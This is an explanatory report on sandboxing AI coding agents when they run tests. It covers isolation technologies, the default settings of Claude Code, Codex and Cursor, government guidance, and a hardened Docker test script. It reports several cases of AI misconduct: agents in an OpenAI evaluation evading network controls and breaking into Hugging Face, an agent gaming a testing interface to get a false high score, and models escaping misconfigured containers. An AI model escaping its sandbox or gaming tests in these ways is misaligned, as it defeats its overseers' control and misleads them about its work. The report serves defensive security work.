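The developer needs only the results of a test run, but the run may also leave behind downloaded packages, altered caches, and processes still running in the background. A later run might then execute something a malicious library left in the environment, as could have happened through Cline's shared cache. Old environments also accumulate secrets and source code from earlier projects, which makes them more valuable to attackers.

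The simplest remedy is to destroy the environment after each run. AgentBay gives every session its own virtual machine and private files, and deletes both when the session ends. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding a long-lived environment on a schedule, perhaps weekly for a virtual machine. This is more convenient, but a malicious program could stay active for days before the next rebuild.

Each harm below has at least one limit that addresses it.

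| Harm | Limits that stop or reduce it |
|---|---|
| A cleanup step deletes the home directory | Files: no writes outside the project |
| A test deletes the project itself | Files: the test gets only a copy |
| A library steals private keys | Files, network and credentials. Any one helps, but together they leave fewer gaps. |
| A test empties the live database | Network and credentials |
| An attacker takes remote control | Network |
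| An endless loop freezes the computer | Computing resources |
| Malware starts again the next day | Files, and destroying the environment |
| A malicious test runner reports a false pass | None |

### What each technology shares with the host

The main sandboxing technologies differ in how much of the host machine the code can still reach, especially in whether the code uses the host's kernel. A flaw in a shared kernel can let code escape the sandbox.

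With operating-system restrictions, the program runs on the normal machine but loses some of its rights. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each action against a list of rules. On Linux, harnesses often combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system and can cut off its network access. Landlock lets a program give up access to files, for itself and everything it starts afterwards. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel.

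A container starts with its own set of files and can access a host folder only if someone connects one, but it still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Small versions such as Firecracker leave out most simulated hardware so that they start quickly.

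| Technology | What it shares with the host | Strength | Speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and often most files for reading | Good against ordinary theft and deletion; exposed to kernel flaws | Almost no delay, and the developer's installed tools still work |
| Container | The kernel, and any connected folders | Similar kernel exposure, but the host's other files are absent | Starts quickly; someone has to prepare an image with the right tools |
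| gVisor | The real kernel, mostly at one remove | Stronger than a plain container, weaker than a virtual machine | Slows programs that make many system calls, and some software doesn't work |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the machine | Strongest of the four | Slower to start and uses more memory |

NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine where possible and notes that the added delay is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. According to Willison, Anthropic uses gVisor for the Claude.ai website and Seatbelt or bubblewrap for Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine. Operating-system restrictions are probably a reasonable compromise for a developer's own project, but a stranger's library is a better candidate for a virtual machine.

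Strong isolation doesn't replace other limits, such as limits on internet access. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran 122 cyberattack exercises with AI models in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, but deliberately left internet access on. This setup protects the institute's own computers but not anyone else's.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Cursor restrict by default

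The table gives each company's documented defaults, as of the date shown, for commands run on a developer's own machine. The details for Cursor come from its *Run Modes* and *sandbox.json reference*.

| | Claude Code, 21 October 2026 | Codex, 7 June 2026 | Cursor, 24–28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes | Yes in the recommended mode, for commands that work inside it |
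| Where can commands write? | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| What can they read? | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Files in general, though users can block chosen paths | Files outside the project too, including private keys in `~/.ssh` |
| What can they connect to? | Nothing at first; the user or a classifier decides on each new site | Nothing | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
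| Technology | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Seatbelt, or Landlock with bubblewrap as a fallback |
| What runs outside? | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local helper programs, excluded commands and approved retries | Commands that the user's rules or an approval let out, and calls to connected apps | Commands that need wider access, approved reruns, web fetches and calls to helper programs |

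Codex has the best default for running tests, because it blocks network access without any setup by the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that package managers and test runners inherit the same limits. OpenAI says it requires its own staff to use the sandbox and doesn't offer them the full-access mode.

By default, Cursor lets commands read private keys and connect to a built-in list of sites, including github.com and several large cloud services, so a program could read secrets and send them to one of those sites. The list also lets package installation work immediately. A developer who wants stricter test runs can limit reading to the project, an option Cursor added on 1 October 2026, and replace the built-in list with a shorter one.

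Claude Code's sandbox restricts network access fairly strictly once turned on, but commands can leave it more easily than users may expect. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user normally gets a prompt, but a rule that approves `pytest` in advance also approves the retry, so the tests can run with full access and without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off. It is also safer to turn on the setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable, because otherwise it runs commands without one. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows itself, as opposed to the Linux system that Windows can host.

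Tests that use a database can fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the database's address, because the sandbox routes connections through a proxy and most database drivers ignore proxies. Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed test also can't directly reach a database already running on the same computer.

Excluding the test command from the sandbox is a quick fix, but it gives every library and test the developer's full rights. A better fix on Linux is a script that starts a temporary database and runs the tests in one sandboxed command, since a command can connect to servers it started itself. The developer can also run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, so that its file tools, hooks and helper programs are inside the boundary too.

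### Official guidance

Government agencies now recommend most of these limits. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend isolating agents so that a failure can't spread, limiting their use of resources, and preventing them from changing the logs that record their actions. They also advise organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access".

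The same guidance recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that might rule out having an agent test a suspicious library. But the risk of a test depends largely on what the code can reach, so a disposable environment with nothing valuable in it could make a dangerous test fairly safe.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says agents should always work in sandboxes, with network access denied by default where possible. For particularly high-risk work, it recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools downloaded in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the sandbox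 advice as meant for higher-risk deployments, so companies should check the NCSC's original text before treating it as a rule for every agent. The NCSC plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels. The strictest allows no outside connections and requires the model to run locally. Few developers could work that way, because the best models run on their makers' servers. However, only the harness needs to contact the model. If the tests run in a separate environment, that environment can stay offline while the harness keeps its connection.

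Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports a recommendation to run AI searches for security flaws in a sandbox, preferably on a test system, through an account with only the necessary permissions. Digital Watch attributes this advice to the UK, but it appears to come from NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026).

Some organizations require sandboxes. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, a standard for software teams at the courts service of England and Wales, says that developers "must sandbox agents" in a development container, which isolates an agent from other projects. This is a useful minimum, but a container alone doesn't determine which sites the agent can reach or which credentials it can use.

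### A complete test run for the shop

The shop's developer can combine the five limits in one script. Codex's cloud version, which runs on OpenAI's computers, follows a similar order. OpenAI says that a setup phase installs dependencies with the network on, and the agent then works offline. Codex makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. A malicious package that runs code during setup could therefore access both the secrets and the network. The shop's script avoids this because it does nothing but download packages while the network is on.

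The script is for Linux with Docker. It assumes that the developer keeps a list of approved packages, with a hash for each, in a folder that the agent can't change. A second file in that folder creates the shop's tables and fills them with invented orders.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -euo pipefail
approved="$HOME/approved/shop"

cleanup() {
  docker rm --force --volumes shop-tests shop-db || true
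  docker volume rm shop-packages || true
}
trap cleanup EXIT

# 1. Download approved packages without running their code
docker run --rm -v "$approved/packages.txt:/packages.txt:ro" \
  -v shop-packages:/packages python:3.14-slim \
  pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
  -r /packages.txt -d /packages

# 2. Start an offline database with invented orders
docker run --detach --name shop-db --network none --log-driver none \
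  --memory 2g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 200 \
  --tmpfs /var/lib/postgresql/data:size=1g \
  -e POSTGRES_PASSWORD=test -e POSTGRES_DB=shop_test postgres:17
timeout 60 sh -c \
  'until docker exec shop-db pg_isready -h 127.0.0.1; do sleep 1; done'
docker exec -i shop-db psql -U postgres shop_test < "$approved/orders.sql"

# 3. Test a copy of the project and keep only the text output
git archive HEAD | timeout -s KILL 600 docker run -i --name shop-tests \
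  --network container:shop-db --log-driver none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /work:exec,mode=1777,size=1g \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 3g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 200 \
  -e HOME=/work -e TMPDIR=/work \
  -e DATABASE_URL=postgres://postgres:test@127.0.0.1/shop_test \
  -v shop-packages:/packages:ro \
  -v "$approved/packages.txt:/packages.txt:ro" \
  python:3.14-slim sh -c '
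    set -e
    mkdir /work/shop && tar -x -C /work/shop
    python -m venv /work/venv
    /work/venv/bin/pip install --no-index --find-links /packages \
      -r /packages.txt
    cd /work/shop && /work/venv/bin/python -m pytest
  ' 2>&1 | head -c 1000000 > "$HOME/shop-results.txt"
```

In the download step, pip accepts only prebuilt wheels whose hashes match the approved list. No package code runs yet, and the container holds neither the project nor any secrets.

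The database container has no outside network connection, and the test container shares its isolated network. The two can communicate with each other but not with the developer's other programs, the company's servers or the internet. If the tests empty every table, the shop loses only invented orders. The database password is in plain text because it gives access to nothing else.

`git archive` copies the last committed version of the project into the test container, so a test that deletes the whole project deletes only the copy. The agent has to commit its changes to a branch first, or the script will test the old code. The copy leaves out files that Git doesn't track, which normally include `.env`, so it wouldn't contain a forgotten file like the one at Wisp.

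The tests can write only to temporary storage of limited size, and the sandbox caps their memory, processor time and number of processes. After ten minutes, the script stops waiting and removes the containers. The sandbox returns at most one megabyte of plain text, rather than a folder of files that someone might later run. This text can still contain a prompt injection, so the agent should treat it as untrusted. When the script finishes or fails, it destroys the containers and the downloaded packages.

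Under this arrangement, a test that calls an outside payment service will fail unless the developer provides a local imitation. The agent also can't add a library by itself, because someone has to put it on the approved list. Downloading every package again for each run takes time, so the developer could keep the packages between runs, as long as the tests can read them but not change them.

The agent must not be able to edit this script or run other Docker commands. Anyone who controls Docker can usually start a container with access to the whole host, so an agent with general Docker access could bypass every limit in the script. In Claude Code, the developer could exclude just this script from the sandbox and keep it outside the folders the agent can write to. When testing code from a stranger, the developer should run the entire script in a disposable virtual machine, because Docker containers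 share the host's kernel.

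## How far can a sandbox be trusted?

A sandbox can fail because nobody turned it on, its settings allow too much, its software has a flaw, or a trusted program outside it later acts on a file written inside it. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, an update can fix a software flaw but doesn't help if the sandbox is off.

### Sandboxes that are off or missing

Some agents have no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, lists none for Aider, OpenCode, Pi or OpenClaw, and Pi's developers left one out deliberately. Users can still run these agents in a container, but they have to set it up themselves.

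Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had done so in the past, and 35 never had. Most of the 35 had never considered it. A third of respondents worked in security, so ordinary developers may use sandboxes even less. But Prasakis found respondents through personal contacts and university forums, and treats the results as an informal signal. Some respondents may also have had a sandbox without knowing it, since 26 respondents used Codex, where it is on by default.

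Running an agent without a sandbox probably causes more harm than any flaw in a sandbox. The sandbox was off in most of the cases where Codex deleted a home directory.

Developers can also believe a sandbox is on when it isn't. Anthropic suggests checking Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to run a command that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home directory. Typing the command into Claude Code's own shell prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

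### Settings that allow too much

Excluding a troublesome tool from the sandbox can expose more than the developer intends. In Claude Code, excluding every Docker command lets Docker do anything it is capable of outside the sandbox, and excluding a script that Claude can edit lets whatever Claude writes in it run there too. Often the tool only needs access to one more folder or website, which the developer can allow while keeping the command in the sandbox.

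The project under test can loosen the sandbox too. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings file could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off in their personal settings. Anthropic has changed this, but a project can still exclude commands from the sandbox unless an administrator locks the sandbox settings for the whole company or the user locks them with an option when starting Claude Code. Anyone examining a stranger's project should make sure these settings are locked.

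In tests described in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026), advanced models told to break out of containers could reliably do so when the containers had common configuration mistakes. However, none solved the hardest scenarios, and every success used a previously disclosed flaw.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Two official records from 2026 describe flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. One of them, *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how malicious code inside the sandbox could cause commands to run with the user's full rights the next time Claude Code started. The flaw affected versions before 2.1.2, in which Anthropic fixed it.

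NVD's *CVE-2026-39861*, published in April, describes a flaw in versions before 2.1.64. An attacker could get files written outside the project without the user being prompted, which could lead to code running outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. Users with standard automatic updates received the fix, but those who update by hand had to install it themselves.

GitHub rated both flaws 7.7 out of 10 for severity. There is little evidence about whether attackers used them. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the original record of the February flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. CISA made it the day the record appeared, so it can't rule out later attacks.

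Updates also can't fix a flaw nobody has found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Files that a trusted program uses later

A sandbox that enforces all its limits can still fail to protect the computer if a test writes a file to the project folder that the developer's code editor or another trusted program later acts on.

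The security company Pillar Security found problems like this in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that three vendors had released patches and Google had downgraded its two issues.

Such patches usually protect particular files or change how one program handles them. They can't cover every tool a developer might install, and a new editor extension may start trusting a file that was harmless before. Even a sandbox designed for this problem can have gaps. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox that can contain all of Claude Code and blocks changes to a list of risky files. On Linux, the sandbox builds this list when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore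 advises users, after an unattended run, to review every folder they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

The shop's test script avoids this problem for test runs by returning only text, but the agent's code edits eventually have to leave the sandbox. Before opening them in an editor, the developer should check the list of changed files for settings and scripts that the agent had no reason to change.

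### What a working sandbox can't prevent

Code in a sandbox can misuse any access it has, however strong the isolation. Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, but the agent can still destroy anything in the project folder it shares with the developer.

Suppose the shop's developer lets the tests contact a delivery company so that one test can check that booking a parcel works. If that test has a faulty loop, it might book a thousand parcels. The requests all go to an approved address with a valid key, so the sandbox would let them through. The delivery company could prevent the damage by offering a practice account, or at least a limit on bookings.

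A sandbox also doesn't make the test results correct. An agent can produce a false pass even without a malicious test runner. During training at OpenAI, an agent was asked to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original package, submitted the copy and got a high score. Someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent could write the package itself.

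The sandbox can also distort test results. A test that needs the payment service may be skipped when there is no network, and pytest still treats the run as successful if the other tests pass. The developer needs to check the number of skipped tests as well as the final result.

The most serious remaining harm may come after the code leaves the sandbox. A library might do nothing suspicious in a container with invented orders and no internet, then steal customer records once the shop's live server loads it. The agent's own code might contain a flaw that no test covers. In both cases the sandbox protects the developer's computer during the test, but not the live server, where the code later runs with access to real data and passwords. The live server therefore needs its own limits on network access and credentials.

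### What isolation costs

Sandboxes often add little running time. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a light sandbox for Linux that adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts, and they measured no slowdown in the Redis database. Heavier systems add more overhead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a system that isolates the separate apps an AI agent uses and added less than 30% overhead to most requests. Another system in the review can restore an earlier state of a sandbox in under 10 milliseconds, so each test can quickly start from a clean state. These figures come from the systems' own developers and don't include the hours people spend getting a sandbox to work.

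Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on a Mac, medium for a ready-made development container, and high for a virtual machine. Of the 33 people in Prasakis's survey who had used a sandbox, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to recreate their tools and logins, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

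Some sandboxes don't work at all. Prasakis tried to install one called VibeBox on two Macs and couldn't run it on either. Its only developer published the first version on 7 February 2026 and made the last change eleven days later. A team that depended on a project like this would also have nobody to fix its security flaws.

Tests that need real services are harder to handle, because somebody has to keep any local imitation up to date. If the shop's payment service starts rejecting a certain kind of card, the imitation will still accept it and the tests will still pass. Many teams will need a few tests that use the real service, preferably in a separate environment with a test account.

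Large companies face these tradeoffs too. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it waited for fixes.

Developers may turn off a sandbox that gets in their way. In Prasakis's survey, about a quarter of the people who had never used one said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. It's unclear from the survey how many of the seven former users gave up out of frustration, but a developer with a failing test and a deadline might exclude the test command from the sandbox and never remove the exclusion.

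A slightly looser sandbox that people leave on could therefore protect them better than a strict one they turn off. SideKernel deliberately gives up some strictness for convenience. For example, when a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac, although Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose harmful services. Prasakis, who designed both SideKernel and the tests, found that SideKernel and Docker's sandbox each passed 19 of the 23 tests, more than the other three sandboxes tested. But the tests checked only which features exist, so they can't show whether people would keep using SideKernel.

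### AI Now's doubts and the case for layers

The AI Now Institute doubts that a sandbox will contain hostile code once that code is running inside it. This is one reason it advises organizations with safety-critical operations not to give untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code.

The institute's own experiment did not test this. The two Claude Code flaws that the institute cites are weaker evidence than they appear, because both had already been fixed in version 2.1.116, the oldest version of Claude Code in the experiment. The July incident supports the institute better, because OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws by themselves. But those agents were unusually capable and were running with reduced safeguards on a test of hacking ability, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary library would escape a sandbox.

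Any one sandbox may fail, which is the argument for using several layers. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code's built-in sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so that an attacker has to get through both. If one layer fails against one attack in 10 and the other against one in 20, and the failures are unrelated, both fail against one attack in 200.

In practice, different layers often fail for related reasons. Two layers won't help if both share the same project folder with an editor outside them. Adding a layer can also weaken another one. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, needs a less strict mode to run inside an ordinary container. The best second layer fails for a different reason than the first. Keeping production passwords off the machine, for instance, limits the damage even if an attacker escapes every sandbox on it.

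OpenAI took this approach after the July incident. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, and spending much more on monitoring the models' reasoning. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a good reason to combine sandboxes with other defenses, but it doesn't show that the combination is too weak to use.

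The dispute depends largely on how often well-configured layers fail, which existing studies don't measure. AISI planted known weaknesses in its containers, so its results don't show how often developers' usual setups fail. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares sandbox technologies by how much of the host they expose, their past flaws, how quickly their makers release fixes, and how well they combine. The comparison helps in choosing a technology, but it doesn't cover sandboxes that are switched off, badly configured or undermined by a trusted program outside them. One system in the *Balkanization* review stopped every high-risk command in its developers' own evaluation, but this is weak evidence that it would stop attackers who keep changing their methods.

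A better experiment would give current agents hostile libraries to test in realistic setups and count how often the code harms anything outside. It would compare no sandbox, one sandbox and several layers, and let the attackers adapt to each. It should also include people checking the same libraries without an agent, because an organization that follows the AI Now Institute's advice still has to check them somehow.

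If hostile code almost never got through layers that a normal team could maintain, the institute's advice would be too strict for most organizations. If attackers regularly found new flaws in every layer, the advice would be right wherever a single escape could be catastrophic. If most harm occurred because a sandbox was turned off or too loose, vendors could prevent more of it by improving default settings than by adding layers.
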